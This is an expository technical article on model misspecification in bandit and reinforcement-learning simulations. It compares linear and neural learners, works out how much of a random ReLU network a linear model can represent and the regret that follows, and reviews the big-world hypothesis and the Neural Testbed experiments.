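# Model misspecification in simulated decision environments: linear learners, neural-network worlds and what follows for deployment

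## Decision problems, learners and the meaning of misspecification

Model misspecification occurs when a learner fits its data with a family of models, such as linear functions, that does not include the process that generated the data. Statisticians have long studied this problem in data that the analyst merely receives. It is harder to reason about when the learner also makes decisions, because those decisions determine what it observes. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, describe a firm that sets high prices and therefore observes demand only at high prices. If the firm's model of demand is wrong, the error affects the next price it sets, which limits the evidence that could correct the error.

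### Bandits, contexts and states

The simplest decision problem of this kind is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A learner has K actions, called arms, and T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and receives a reward drawn from a fixed distribution that depends only on that arm. It does not see the rewards the other arms would have given. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the example of a news site that chooses one headline for each visitor and counts the clicks.

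In a contextual bandit, the learner receives information, called the context, before each choice. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who reads a patient's history, prescribes a treatment and observes the outcome, but never sees how the same patient would have done on another treatment. The doctor's earlier prescriptions do not affect which patients arrive later.

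A Markov decision process does not assume that independence. The learner's action in each state brings a reward and also affects which state comes next. For example, a robot that steps onto a slope must take its next step from the slope. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) describes such a process as a sequence of contextual bandits whose context depends on earlier states and actions. The definition also requires that the learner can see the whole state. If it sees only part of the state, the problem becomes a partially observed Markov decision process, as Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*.

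A policy is a rule that maps each context or state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The usual measure of a learner's performance is regret, the reward it loses compared with always taking the best action. For a bandit in which arm a has mean reward μ(a) and the best arm has mean μₘₐₓ, the regret after t rounds is

R(t) = t·μₘₐₓ − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₜ)].

When rewards depend on a context, the best action may change from round to round, and the learner is compared with the best action in each round. In a Markov decision process, the benchmark is the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Because the formula uses mean rewards, a lucky draw from a bad arm does not reduce regret. Suppose three arms have means of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. A learner that settles on the 0.8 arm loses 0.1 per round, or 100 over a thousand rounds, so its regret grows linearly with time (linear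 regret). If regret grows more slowly than time (sublinear regret), the average loss per round tends to zero.

### How the learners work

Foster and Rakhlin split decision making into estimating the rewards, which any supervised learning method can do, and using an exploration rule to turn the estimates into choices. Linear learners can estimate the rewards with ridge regression, which uses the feature vectors x and rewards r from past rounds to find the weights θ that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors plus a penalty of λ times the squared length of θ. If the past feature vectors form the rows of a matrix X, the solution is θ̂ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀr, and the predicted reward for a new x is xᵀθ̂. The penalty keeps the weights small while data are scarce.

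A greedy learner takes the action with the highest predicted reward, and it can get stuck on an inferior one. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows how this can happen with the three arms above. Suppose the 0.7 arm yields a reward on each of its first two trials, while the estimates for the untried arms stay at 0.5. The greedy learner keeps pulling the 0.7 arm, its estimate settles near 0.7, and it never discovers that both other arms are better.

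Under the ε-greedy rule, the learner takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and picks any action at random with probability ε. It therefore keeps trying every arm, including those that the data have almost ruled out.

LinUCB directs its exploration instead. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) designed it in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* for choosing stories on Yahoo's front page. For each arm the algorithm keeps a matrix A, which starts as the identity, and a vector b, which starts at zero. In every round it goes through four steps:

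1. Compute the ridge estimate θ̂ = A⁻¹b for each arm.
2. Score each arm as xᵀθ̂ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x), the predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, where the constant α sets the size of the bonus.
3. Take the arm with the highest score and observe the reward r.
4. For that arm, add xxᵀ to A and r·x to b.

The bonus shrinks for feature vectors that resemble those already tried, so a high score means either a good arm or a little-known one.

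Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores by random draws. The learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over models. Each round it draws one model from its current distribution, takes the best action under that model, observes the reward, and updates the distribution by Bayes' rule. Russo and colleagues give an example in which two arms have each had a thousand trials, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third has had five trials with two successes. Thompson sampling picks these arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The ε-greedy rule would explore the second arm as often as the third, even though the second is almost certainly not the best.

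A linear agent predicts reward as a weighted sum of given features, and to use Thompson sampling it needs a posterior over the weights. *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) gives formulas for this posterior that are exact if the reward equals xᵀβ, for some fixed weights β, plus Gaussian noise. Neither Thompson sampling with this posterior nor LinUCB has a built-in signal that its model class is wrong. LinUCB's bonus depends on the feature vectors the learner has tried, not on how well a linear function fits the rewards. The linear posterior narrows as observations accumulate, whether or not the rewards are linear. Riquelme and colleagues' learner also estimates the noise level, so a poor fit does widen its posterior, but more data still narrows it.

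### Well-specified and misspecified

Let g(· | a) be the true reward distribution for action a, and let f(· | a, θ) be the distribution the learner's model assigns under parameter θ. Dai and colleagues call the model misspecified if no single θ makes g(· | a) = f(· | a, θ) for every action a. If such a θ exists, the model is well-specified, or realizable.

The words "single" and "every" both matter. Suppose two arms have true mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, and the learner considers only two models, one with means (0.6, 0.7) and one with means (0.3, 0.4). Each arm's true mean appears in one of the models, but neither model is right about both arms, and both rank the worse arm higher.

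Much of the bandit literature uses a looser definition that concerns only the mean. Guarantees often assume that the mean reward belongs to a particular class, such as functions linear in some transformation of the context. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (2021) calls this assumption tenuous. The noise around the mean may then have any distribution, as in the analysis in *Bypassing the Monster* (2020). So a learner that assumes Gaussian noise when rewards are binary is misspecified under the definition of Dai and colleagues but may still be well-specified in the mean.

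A model's misspecification can be measured in the worst case or on average. In *Leveraging Good Representations in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021), the true mean reward is a linear part plus a remainder whose absolute value never exceeds ε. This ε is the worst-case misspecification level and is unrelated to the ε in ε-greedy. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (Guo and Xu, 2026) uses an average instead. It defines the best linear projection as the θ for which the average of x(y − xᵀθ) is zero, where y is the observed reward. This θ minimises the mean squared error.

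The two measures can give different best fits even for a simple curve. Let the true mean reward be x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the learner fit straight lines. The line with the smallest worst-case error is x − 1/8, which is never off by more than 0.125. The line with the smallest average squared error is x − 1/6. Its root-mean-square error is only about 0.075, but its error is 0.167 at both ends of the interval. The best line on average also depends on where the data lie: if x falls only between 0.9 and 1, its slope is 1.9 instead of 1. Which member of a misspecified class fits best on average therefore depends on the distribution of contexts and actions, and in a decision problem the learner's own policy partly determines that distribution.

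### Where a model can be wrong

The most obvious place for misspecification is the shape of the reward function. The learner assumes a linear function, but the true one is a curve or a neural network with many interacting inputs. Guo and Xu point out that practitioners often choose a simple working model on purpose, because a richer one would be unstable on small, noisy data sets such as those from a mobile-health trial.

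An error in the noise distribution is harder to notice. Russo and colleagues simulated a commuter who learns which route to work is fastest. The delays had common causes, such as weather that slows every road on the same day, but one version of the learner treated each road's delay as independent. It modelled the delays on each road correctly but ignored the dependence between them, so it counted a single bad morning as many separate pieces of evidence. A version of Thompson sampling that modelled the dependence did substantially better.

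A wrong prior usually does less harm. In another simulation by Russo and colleagues, three arms had success rates that averaged roughly 2%, 1% and 0.5%, and Thompson sampling started from a uniform prior, under which every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. The learner took longer to find the best arm and had higher regret than one with the right prior. Data can still correct a uniform prior because it rules nothing out. But if a prior gives the truth zero probability, no amount of data can correct it, and it is in effect a misspecified model class.

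Features can be missing or measured with error. If clicks depend on a visitor's mood and the learner cannot observe moods, each context it does observe still has a true average reward, which may or may not be linear. The learner certainly loses the extra reward available to a policy that could use the mood, but whether this loss counts as regret depends on the benchmark. Measurement error distorts the fitted weights, even where the reward is exactly linear in the true features.

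In a Markov decision process, the learner's model of the transition rule can also be wrong. A common form of this error is using a contextual bandit for a problem that needs a Markov decision process. The online shop in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) starts out as a bandit problem because each interaction lasts one step and then the customer checks out. If today's discount changes who comes back tomorrow, a learner that models each day's reward perfectly can still choose badly.

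### Problems that resemble misspecification

A learner can have the right model but compute its posterior inaccurately. Exact posteriors are impractical to compute for most complex models, so Thompson sampling often draws from an approximation. In *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) simulated two arms with mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 and gave the learner a correct Gaussian model of the noise. They then multiplied the standard deviation of the posterior by 4.5 or by 0.3 before each draw. The learner explored too much with the widened posterior and too little with the narrowed one, and in both cases had higher regret over 100 rounds than exact Thompson sampling. Phan and colleagues also proved that regret can be linear in the worst case, however small the fixed limit on the approximation error, but this result depends on how the error is measured.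 *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (2022) proves that regret can be sublinear if the gap between the true and approximate posteriors is bounded in both directions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard but asymmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are.

This distinction complicates comparisons between linear and neural learners. Riquelme and colleagues note that linear methods lack representational power but have accurate uncertainty estimates. Neural networks can represent far more, but their posteriors are only approximate. A difference in performance between the two therefore reflects both the model class and the inference.

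A changing environment can produce symptoms similar to those of misspecification. If success rates drift, a learner that assumes they are constant will fall behind, and in a broad sense its model is wrong. Russo and colleagues address drift by letting the learner discount or discard old observations and keep exploring indefinitely, and they note that no algorithm can then promise regret that vanishes with time. This remedy does not correct misspecification in a fixed environment, because old data there are as valid as new data and discarding them does not add the true model to the model class. Erratic behaviour alone is not enough to tell the two problems apart, since Dai and colleagues show that Thompson sampling with wrong models can oscillate forever in an environment that never changes.

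In AI alignment, "reward misspecification" usually means a badly chosen objective. A news site that wants informed readers but rewards its algorithm for clicks has this problem. Even if the algorithm models clicks perfectly and has zero regret, the site will still fail to achieve its aim, because regret measures only the reward that the designer wrote down. Reward misspecification and model misspecification can occur together when the reward is itself a fitted model, as when developers train language models on human ratings.

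### Why researchers simulate

Computing regret requires the mean reward of every action in every round, including actions the learner did not take. Field data do not contain all these means. Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on a log of more than 33 million events from Yahoo's front page, in which the articles had been assigned at random, and found that it received 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored context. This result ranks the two algorithms but does not show how far either fell short of the best possible choices, since nobody knows the probability that a given visitor would click on each article.

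In a simulator, the researcher writes the data-generating process and so knows every mean. Regret can then be calculated exactly, apart from the randomness of the runs, which Russo and colleagues reduce by averaging over ten thousand repetitions. The researcher can also fit the best model in the class directly to the truth to measure the misspecification level, and can change one assumption while holding the rest fixed, as in the commuter example. A neural bandit, whose rewards come from a randomly drawn neural network, gives the researcher a complicated reward function that is still fully known. It is one choice among many, and a linear learner may do better or worse with other complicated reward functions.

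### Approximation, estimation and exploration

Let f be the true mean-reward function, h the best function in the learner's class, and ĥ the function that the learner has fitted so far. The error in its predictions is

f − ĥ = (f − h) + (h − ĥ).

The term f − h is the approximation error and h − ĥ is the estimation error. A learner also gives up reward when it explores, which means taking an action that looks worse in order to learn about it.

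Slivkins's analysis of a simple algorithm, explore-first, shows how estimation and exploration trade off. With two arms, T rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, the algorithm tries each arm N times and then commits to the one with the higher average. Exploration loses at most N in total. Each later round loses at most an amount of order √(log T / N), because the averages are still imprecise. A larger N increases the loss from exploration but reduces the loss in later rounds, and with N near T^(2/3) the average loss per round goes to zero as T grows. The calculation has no approximation error because a separate average for each arm can represent any set of mean rewards. The learner therefore cannot be misspecified in the mean.

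If the learner replaces the table of averages with a linear function of features, its error includes a term f − h, which contains neither N nor T. More data moves ĥ towards h, so it can reduce the estimation error and the reward lost to exploration, but not f − h. To reduce f − h, the learner needs a larger class or better features, and a larger class generally takes more data to fit. *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability* (2020) bounds regret in terms of the distance between the best model in the class and the truth, which is zero under the assumption of realizability. Prediction error does not always reduce reward, however. In an example from the same paper, the best linear approximation to a nonlinear truth picks the right action in every context.

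Estimation error and the loss from exploration do not shrink automatically either. The greedy learner stuck on the 0.7 arm has an estimation error that never shrinks. An ε-greedy learner that holds ε at 0.1 on the same three arms loses an average of 0.1 on each random pick, so it keeps losing an average of 0.01 per round even with perfect estimates. A regret floor, where the loss per round levels off above zero, is therefore not enough to diagnose misspecification. In a simulator, the researcher can check by computing h and calculating what its choices would have earned.

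## How much of a neural network a simpler model can represent

The true function, the model class and the distribution of inputs together determine the size of the approximation error f − h. When the model class is linear and the true function is a very wide random neural network, a short calculation gives this size, and one more step gives how much the error reduces reward.

### The best linear approximation

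Guo and Xu's best linear projection, the linear function with the smallest mean squared error, has an explicit formula. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, write X for the vector of inputs, with a 1 at the front to allow for an intercept, and μ(X) for the true mean reward at X. The best linear approximation is then βᵀX, with

β = E[XXᵀ]⁻¹ E[X μ(X)],

where E averages over the distribution of inputs. In geometric terms, βᵀX is the least-squares projection of the true function onto the set of linear functions. Any observed reward Y then splits into

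Y = βᵀX + η(X) + ε,

where η is the nonlinearity and ε the noise. The nonlinearity is uncorrelated with every input, so no further linear adjustment can shrink it. It also follows that the variance of the mean reward is the variance of βᵀX plus the variance of η. The fraction that belongs to βᵀX is the linear share.

*Models as Approximations II* (2016) shows that the slope of the best line depends on the input distribution, as it did for x², if and only if the true function is nonlinear. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), the building block of most simulated networks, is one example. It outputs max(0, x), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If x is normally distributed, the slope of the best line through this function equals the fraction of inputs that are positive. With a standard deviation of 1, the slope is 0.5 when the inputs centre on 0, 0.84 when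 they centre on 1, and 0.16 when they centre on −1. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) uses Stein's lemma, the identity behind this rule, to convert whole networks into their best linear approximations without fitting to data.

Nonlinearity also makes β harder to estimate. If the inputs are random, two samples from the same curve give different fitted lines even when the rewards contain no noise, and the textbook formula for the uncertainty of a slope doesn't account for this. In Buja and colleagues' regression on homelessness across 505 census tracts in Los Angeles, standard errors that stay valid when the model is wrong ranged from 0.58 to 1.84 times the textbook ones. If a linear learner's posterior relies on the textbook formula, it can therefore be too narrow for some weights and too wide for others.

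### A very wide random network

The following worked example is the author's own calculation, based on published results about wide networks. The inputs are uniformly distributed on a high-dimensional sphere. The reward is the output of a network with ReLU hidden layers, no biases and independent, normally distributed weights.

With one hidden layer, each hidden unit's output can be split as max(0, u) = u/2 + |u|/2. Summed over the hidden units, the u/2 terms form a linear function of the input. The |u|/2 terms form a function with the same value at x and at −x, and on a sphere such a function is uncorrelated with every linear one, so the projection onto linear functions is the sum of the u/2 terms. Both sums have the same mean square on average, so the linear part accounts for half of the total. Part of the other half is a constant, because |u| is positive on average. For normal u, the constant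 is 2/π of that half, or 1/π ≈ 0.318 of the total. It is best left out, because it adds the same amount to every action and cannot affect a choice. The linear share of what remains is 0.5/(1 − 0.318), or about 73%.

The identity does not extend to a second hidden layer, which needs a more general tool, the kernel. Take two inputs whose directions have cosine ρ. The kernel k(ρ) is the average, over random draws of the network, of the product of its two outputs, scaled to equal 1 when the inputs coincide. As *Avoiding Kernel Fixed Points* (2020) explains, the outputs of an ever wider network become jointly normal, so that the kernel determines their distribution, and each layer's kernel follows from that of the layer before. Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2016), in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks*, give the ReLU kernel and its power series:

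k(ρ) = [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)]/π = 1/π + ρ/2 + ρ²/(2π) + ρ⁴/(24π) + …

In high dimensions, the coefficients of this series are the variances of the constant, linear, quadratic and higher parts of the function. This follows from a theorem in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (Yang and Salman, 2019). In d dimensions there are about dʲ/j! independent functions of degree j, and the variance of the random network along each one approaches the j-th derivative of k at zero, divided by dʲ. Multiplying the number of functions by the variance of each gives the j-th derivative divided by j!, which is the j-th coefficient of the series. For one hidden layer, the first two coefficients are 1/π and 1/2, which agrees with the direct argument.

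For two hidden layers the kernel is k(k(ρ)). Its constant term is k(1/π) ≈ 0.494. The derivative of k is k′(ρ) = (π − arccos ρ)/π, so by the chain rule the linear coefficient is k′(1/π) × k′(0) ≈ 0.603 × 0.5 ≈ 0.302. The linear term therefore accounts for 0.302/0.506, or about 60%, of the non-constant variance. A third hidden layer would lower this share to about 51%.

| Author's own calculation, many input dimensions | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
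|---|---|---|
| Constant part | 0.318 | 0.494 |
| Linear part | 0.500 | 0.302 |
| Quadratic part | 0.159 | 0.138 |
| Higher parts | 0.023 | 0.067 |
| Linear share of non-constant variance | 73% | 60% |
| Linear and quadratic share together | 97% | 87% |

### From variance to decisions

Suppose that a learner knows the best linear fit exactly, that it chooses in each round among 1,000 new actions drawn at random from the sphere, and that the non-constant part of the reward is scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The largest of 1,000 normal draws is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, by the formulas in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, so the best action's reward is about 3.24 higher than a typical one's.

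Each action's reward is the sum of a linear part L, with variance s, and a nonlinear part N, with variance 1 − s. The learner picks the action with the largest L, which averages √s × 3.24. In a very wide network, N is independent of L, so the chosen action's N averages zero. The action's expected reward is therefore √s × 3.24, or 2.78 with one hidden layer and 2.50 with two.

A linear learner with the best possible fit still has regret of a little under half a standard deviation per round when the network has one hidden layer, and about 0.74 standard deviations when it has two. More data cannot improve the fit, so it cannot lower this regret floor. The fit is for actions spread evenly over the sphere, and a learner that favours some actions would arrive at a different one. The share of reward lost is smaller than the share of variance missed, because reward depends on the square root of the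 share of variance captured. With one hidden layer, the linear model misses 27% of the variance but loses only 14% of the attainable reward, and with two layers it misses 40% and loses 23%.

Adding all squares and pairwise products of the inputs as features would raise the expected reward to about 3.19 and 3.02. With 100 inputs, this adds 5,050 coefficients to estimate, so a learner with little data may still do better with the linear model.

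The calculated floor holds only if the actions are new in each round. If the same 1,000 actions returned every round and their feature vectors were linearly independent, a linear function could match all 1,000 rewards exactly. The linear learner would then be well-specified on every action it faced, even though the network is nonlinear.

### Where the calculation breaks down

In few dimensions, the averages change and individual networks vary widely around them. With one hidden layer, the average variance of the linear part is about 75% of the average non-constant variance in 10 dimensions, 80% in 3 and 84% in 2. But in two dimensions the linear part has only two coefficients, which may be large in one network and near zero in another. The figure of 3.24 also fails, because a linear function on a sphere in d dimensions never exceeds its mean by more than √d standard deviations, or 3.16 in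 10 dimensions.

In narrow networks, the reward a linear model earns cannot be inferred from the share of variance it explains. In the extreme case of a single hidden unit, the reward is a × max(0, u), and a linear fit still explains about 73% of the variance, yet choosing actions by that fit causes no regret. If a is positive, the fit ranks actions by u and so puts the best one first. If a is negative, it puts the action with the most negative u first, where the reward is zero, the highest such a network can give. Networks of moderate width are closer to the infinite-width limit. Yang and Salman used the theory of infinitely wide networks to explain how networks with two hidden layers of only 40 units behave.

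Some simulators, such as the Neural Testbed, convert the network's outputs into probabilities. A logistic function preserves which action is best but shrinks the differences among the highest outputs. For a network with one hidden layer whose outputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best of 1,000 actions succeeds with probability about 0.96, and the linear learner's choice with probability about 0.93. A steeper function would shrink this gap further, while a flatter one would keep the rewards nearly proportional to the outputs.

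The researcher's other settings matter as much. Yang and Salman gave weights and biases the same variance, 2, in ReLU networks with two hidden layers and seven binary inputs, and the constant component accounted for more than 80% of the variance. With many inputs, biases of that size would raise the linear share of the remaining variance from 60% to about 77%. With an S-shaped activation function and no biases, most of the variance was linear. But when the same kind of network had 32 layers and a weight variance of 4, the variance was spread equally over all 64 components of odd degree. Seven of those are linear, so the linear share was 11%. The problem a linear learner faces in a simulation that uses "a random neural network" can therefore range from nearly linear to nearly hopeless.

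Training also affects how well a simpler model can approximate a network. Belrose and Rigg trained a network with one hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits and computed its best linear and quadratic approximations at successive stages, for inputs that imitated the digit images. The linear fit improved over the first few hundred steps, began to worsen sharply between steps 500 and 1,000, and kept worsening until about step 4,000. The quadratic fit barely changed over that period and still explained over 95% of the variance at the end. When they removed from the images the ten directions that the linear approximation used, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance, although people could still read the digits. A trained network may therefore be less linear than it was early in training and still get much of its accuracy from features that a linear model can find.

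### The big-world argument

A linear learner in a neural-network world has an obvious remedy, a larger model. A learner with the same architecture as the simulator's network would be well-specified, although it would still have to find the right weights. Some researchers who study continual learning, in which a learner never stops adapting, argue that no model is large enough for the real world. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, trace the name of this idea to Javed and Sutton. With its tacit steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

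1. Every agent has finite capacity.
2. The world contains the agent and much else.
3. A complete model of the world would therefore need more capacity than the agent has.
4. What the model leaves out affects what the agent will observe.
5. So the agent's prediction error never reaches zero, however large the agent is.

The first premise is hard to dispute. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) derives it from physics: an agent is part of the universe, so its memory, rate of computation and channel to the environment are all finite.

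*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) develops the second and third premises. It contrasts a man playing a video game, who can hold the whole game in his head, with a robot that is part of the world it acts on and therefore smaller than that world. Bayesian learning normally assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. The player can meet this condition, but the robot cannot store even one complete, detailed hypothesis about the world.

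Without realizability, Demski and Garrabrant note, a learner's posteriors can oscillate forever, its probabilities may not match frequencies, and it can badly estimate means, hidden variables and causal structure. The one guarantee that survives is that a Bayesian learner's total prediction loss, measured in log probability, exceeds that of any hypothesis with prior probability p by at most log(1/p). For a prior probability of one in a thousand, the limit is 6.9 over all time. But the learner's hypotheses may all be poor, and the guarantee covers only predictions. The known optimality results for the actions of AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, assume realizability.

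Self-reference makes accurate modelling even harder, because the agent's model is part of the world it has to represent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a mapmaker who must draw the final route of an unfinished road, while the builders read the map and deliberately choose a different route, so no map can be accurate, however large it is.

The third premise has a gap, however, which Demski and Garrabrant themselves point out. An agent smaller than the world might know the correct physics and the initial conditions but be unable to work out most of the consequences. In that case the true model is in the agent's class, and the agent is limited only by computation. Bayesian theory does not readily describe such an agent, because it assumes that a reasoner knows everything its beliefs imply.

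### Error as a function of capacity

Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, put the argument in a form that simulations can test. They define an agent's capacity c as the most information its internal state may hold about its past observations. The agent's error is the long-run average divergence between two predictions of the next observation, one made from the full history and the other from the agent's state. L(c) is the lowest error any agent of capacity c can achieve. An environment is k-complex if L(c) shrinks in proportion to 1/cᵏ. In a 1-complex environment, for example, ten times the capacity cuts the lowest achievable error to a tenth.

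Under this definition, the error is positive at every finite capacity, as the big-world argument requires, but it approaches zero as capacity grows. Kumar and colleagues borrowed the power law from studies of language models, whose prediction error keeps falling as developers add computing power. In many classical statistical problems, the error falls exponentially instead, so enlarging a moderately large model reduces it very little. Kumar and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks for continual learning have this weakness.

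Kumar and colleagues use the example of Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next value depends on its present value and those of its two neighbours. With an infinite row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation. They simulated 32 cells, showed 16 of them to networks of various sizes, and trained the networks to predict those 16 cells up to 16 steps ahead. For longer-range predictions, doubling the network's size roughly halved the error.

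The result shows that a very simple simulator can reward extra capacity over a useful range, but not that this range is unlimited. A row of 32 cells has finitely many states, and Kumar and colleagues note that an agent with unbounded capacity could reconstruct the full state from its history. The complete rule has only eight entries, so a small learner could represent it exactly and still predict badly because half the cells are hidden. The experiment also varied the depth and width of the networks, whereas the definition limits information about the past.

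Lewandowski and colleagues object that a limit imposed by the experimenter is arbitrary, and derive one from the agent's position in the world. They treat the agent as a finite machine running inside an unbounded computational environment, such as Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that follow one local rule. The agent occupies a finite region, so its capacity is finite, and they prove that some sequences of inputs and outputs are beyond it. Enlarging the agent never removes this limit, because the environment is unbounded.

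They also prove that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal, but only for an unusual objective, "interactivity", which means behaviour that is complex yet predictable from its own past. An agent that maximises reward on an ordinary task may lose nothing by stopping once it has found the best policy. More expressive models also did no better in their experiment, where the agent observed only its own actions. Deep networks with ReLU units failed to sustain interactivity, while deep linear networks sustained it and improved as they grew, so the ability to represent more functions is evidently different from the ability to keep learning.

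### Fixed tasks and the remaining error in decisions

One reply to the big-world argument is that no agent can model everything, but that this doesn't matter for a given task. Lewandowski and colleagues concede the point for standard reinforcement learning, where the environment usually has bounded capacity and a designer can always scale the agent beyond it. The same is true of a simulator. A random network with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units has about 1.1 million weights, far more than a linear learner's 100 but far fewer than large modern models have, so misspecification in such a simulator is the researcher's choice.

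A further reply is that decisions need much less information than predictions do. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about the environment an action must carry to achieve a given expected reward. If there are finitely many actions, this amount never exceeds the logarithm of the number of actions. Specifying the best of 1,000 actions therefore takes at most 10 bits, even if the rewards come from a network with a million weights. They call an environment open-ended if an agent can keep raising its reward by acquiring useful information at a steady rate. They prove that two standard problems, bandits with finitely many arms and linear bandits with finitely many features and Gaussian noise, are not open-ended.

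Those 10 bits are the information in the final choice, and the learner may need to find out much more than that to make it. The figure also applies to one fixed set of actions. When new actions arrive every round, as in the worked example, the learner needs a rule for ranking actions it has never tried, so the quality of its model matters again.

An environment can be open-ended, and too big for an agent, even when its reward is exactly linear. In one that Zhu and Van Roy construct, an action switches on any finite number of components from an infinite list, and each of these adds its own unknown weight to the reward. The weights are normally distributed with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so about 16% of them are positive and there is always another worth finding. An agent that considers only a fixed finite part of the list soon runs out of useful things to learn.

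The case for a larger model therefore depends on how much extra reward it would earn, which prediction error measures only indirectly. In the worked example with two hidden layers, quadratic features would cut the regret floor from about 0.74 to 0.22 standard deviations per round, and a network of the right architecture could in principle remove it. Even the larger floor may be too small to justify the extra data and computation if the actions differ in value by a few cents, but the smaller one may still be too large if the actions are medical treatments.

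## Experiments with linear and neural agents

The regret floors were calculated for a linear learner that starts with its best fit. An actual linear learner has to estimate that fit from the rewards of its own choices. A neural learner's model class may contain the true reward function, but it has many more weights to estimate. Experiments are needed to determine which learner has lower regret over a given number of rounds.

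### The Neural Testbed

In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022) built a simulator that labels data with randomly drawn neural networks. Each network has two inputs, two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and one output for each of two classes. The simulator divides the outputs by a temperature, which sets how noisy the labels are, and converts them into class probabilities. A learner receives between 1 and 1,000 labelled points and then predicts the labels of new ones. Its score is the Kullback–Leibler loss, which is zero for a perfect predictor. This loss is the average of log(p/q), where p is the true probability of the label that occurs and q is the probability the learner gave it.

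The first experiment compared uniform guessing, logistic regression (the standard linear model for two classes) and a tuned network with the simulator's architecture. Osband and colleagues concluded that the testbed is not trivial to solve without a deep architecture. With two inputs, logistic regression has only three coefficients, so its estimation error should be small after a few dozen data points, and more data after that should mainly help the network.

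The tuned network predicted 79.3% of labels correctly and had a loss of 0.129. Six more elaborate neural learners, each designed to represent uncertainty about the network's weights, had similar losses, between 0.122 and 0.130. The learners differed clearly only when they had to predict ten labels at once.

### Joint and marginal predictions

A marginal prediction gives the probability of one label for one input, while a joint prediction gives the probability of a combination of labels for several inputs. Osband and colleagues explain the difference with two coins. The first is known to be fair. The second always lands on the same side, which is unknown and equally likely to be heads or tails. The marginal prediction for one toss of either coin is 50% heads. For two tosses, the joint prediction gives two heads a probability of 1/4 with the fair coin and 1/2 with the other.

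Someone who wants as many heads as possible should start with the second coin, keep tossing it if it lands heads, and otherwise switch to the fair coin. Over 100 tosses, this plan yields 74.75 heads on average, compared with 50 from the fair coin alone. Marginal predictions give no reason to try the second coin, because they do not distinguish a random coin from one whose bias is unknown.

Ignoring this distinction can do more harm as the number of actions grows. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) gives an example in which every action but one is known to yield a reward half the time. The remaining action yields a reward either always or never. Exact Thompson sampling soon tries that action, and its regret stays below a fixed limit however many actions there are. A learner that relies on marginal predictions can find that action only by chance, so its regret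 grows in proportion to the number of actions.

An epistemic neural network is a network that can make joint predictions. It has an extra input z, a random index whose distribution the designer fixes in advance. If the output for an input x changes with z, the learner is still uncertain about x. The joint probability of several labels is

P(y₁, …, yₙ) = average over z of P(y₁ | x₁, z) × … × P(yₙ | xₙ, z).

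For the second coin, z would select "always heads" or "always tails", and the average for two heads would be (1 × 1 + 0 × 0)/2 = 1/2. The simplest such network is an ensemble, a set of networks trained from different random starting weights, where z selects the member. An epinet uses less computation. It is a small network that takes z and the internal features of a large network, and adds its output to the large network's prediction. With either design, the learner can approximate Thompson sampling by drawing one z and taking the action that looks best under it.

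A linear agent with a posterior over its weights makes joint predictions in the same way, using the sampled weights as z. If the true reward is not linear, its marginal predictions will be inaccurate. But it calculates exactly how its predictions depend on each other under its model, which most neural learners can only approximate.

On the testbed's ten-label score, the plain network had a loss of 1.367 and an ordinary ensemble was barely better, at 1.356. Adding a different fixed random network to each ensemble member, so that the members keep disagreeing where data are scarce, cut the loss to 1.015. A method that samples whole networks from an approximate posterior had the lowest loss, 0.947, but it required orders of magnitude more computation.

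### The neural bandit

To test decision-making, Osband and colleagues drew 1,000 actions from a 50-dimensional normal distribution and used a random neural network to set each action's probability of giving a reward of 1 rather than 0. Six neural learners used Thompson sampling to choose among these same actions at each of 50,000 steps. All six improved with time, but their regret differed widely.

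Osband and colleagues then compared each learner's total regret with its losses on the two-input testbed. The correlation between regret and the joint loss was 0.69, so learners with worse joint predictions tended to have higher regret. The correlation with the marginal loss was −0.12, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.09, which is compatible with no relationship.

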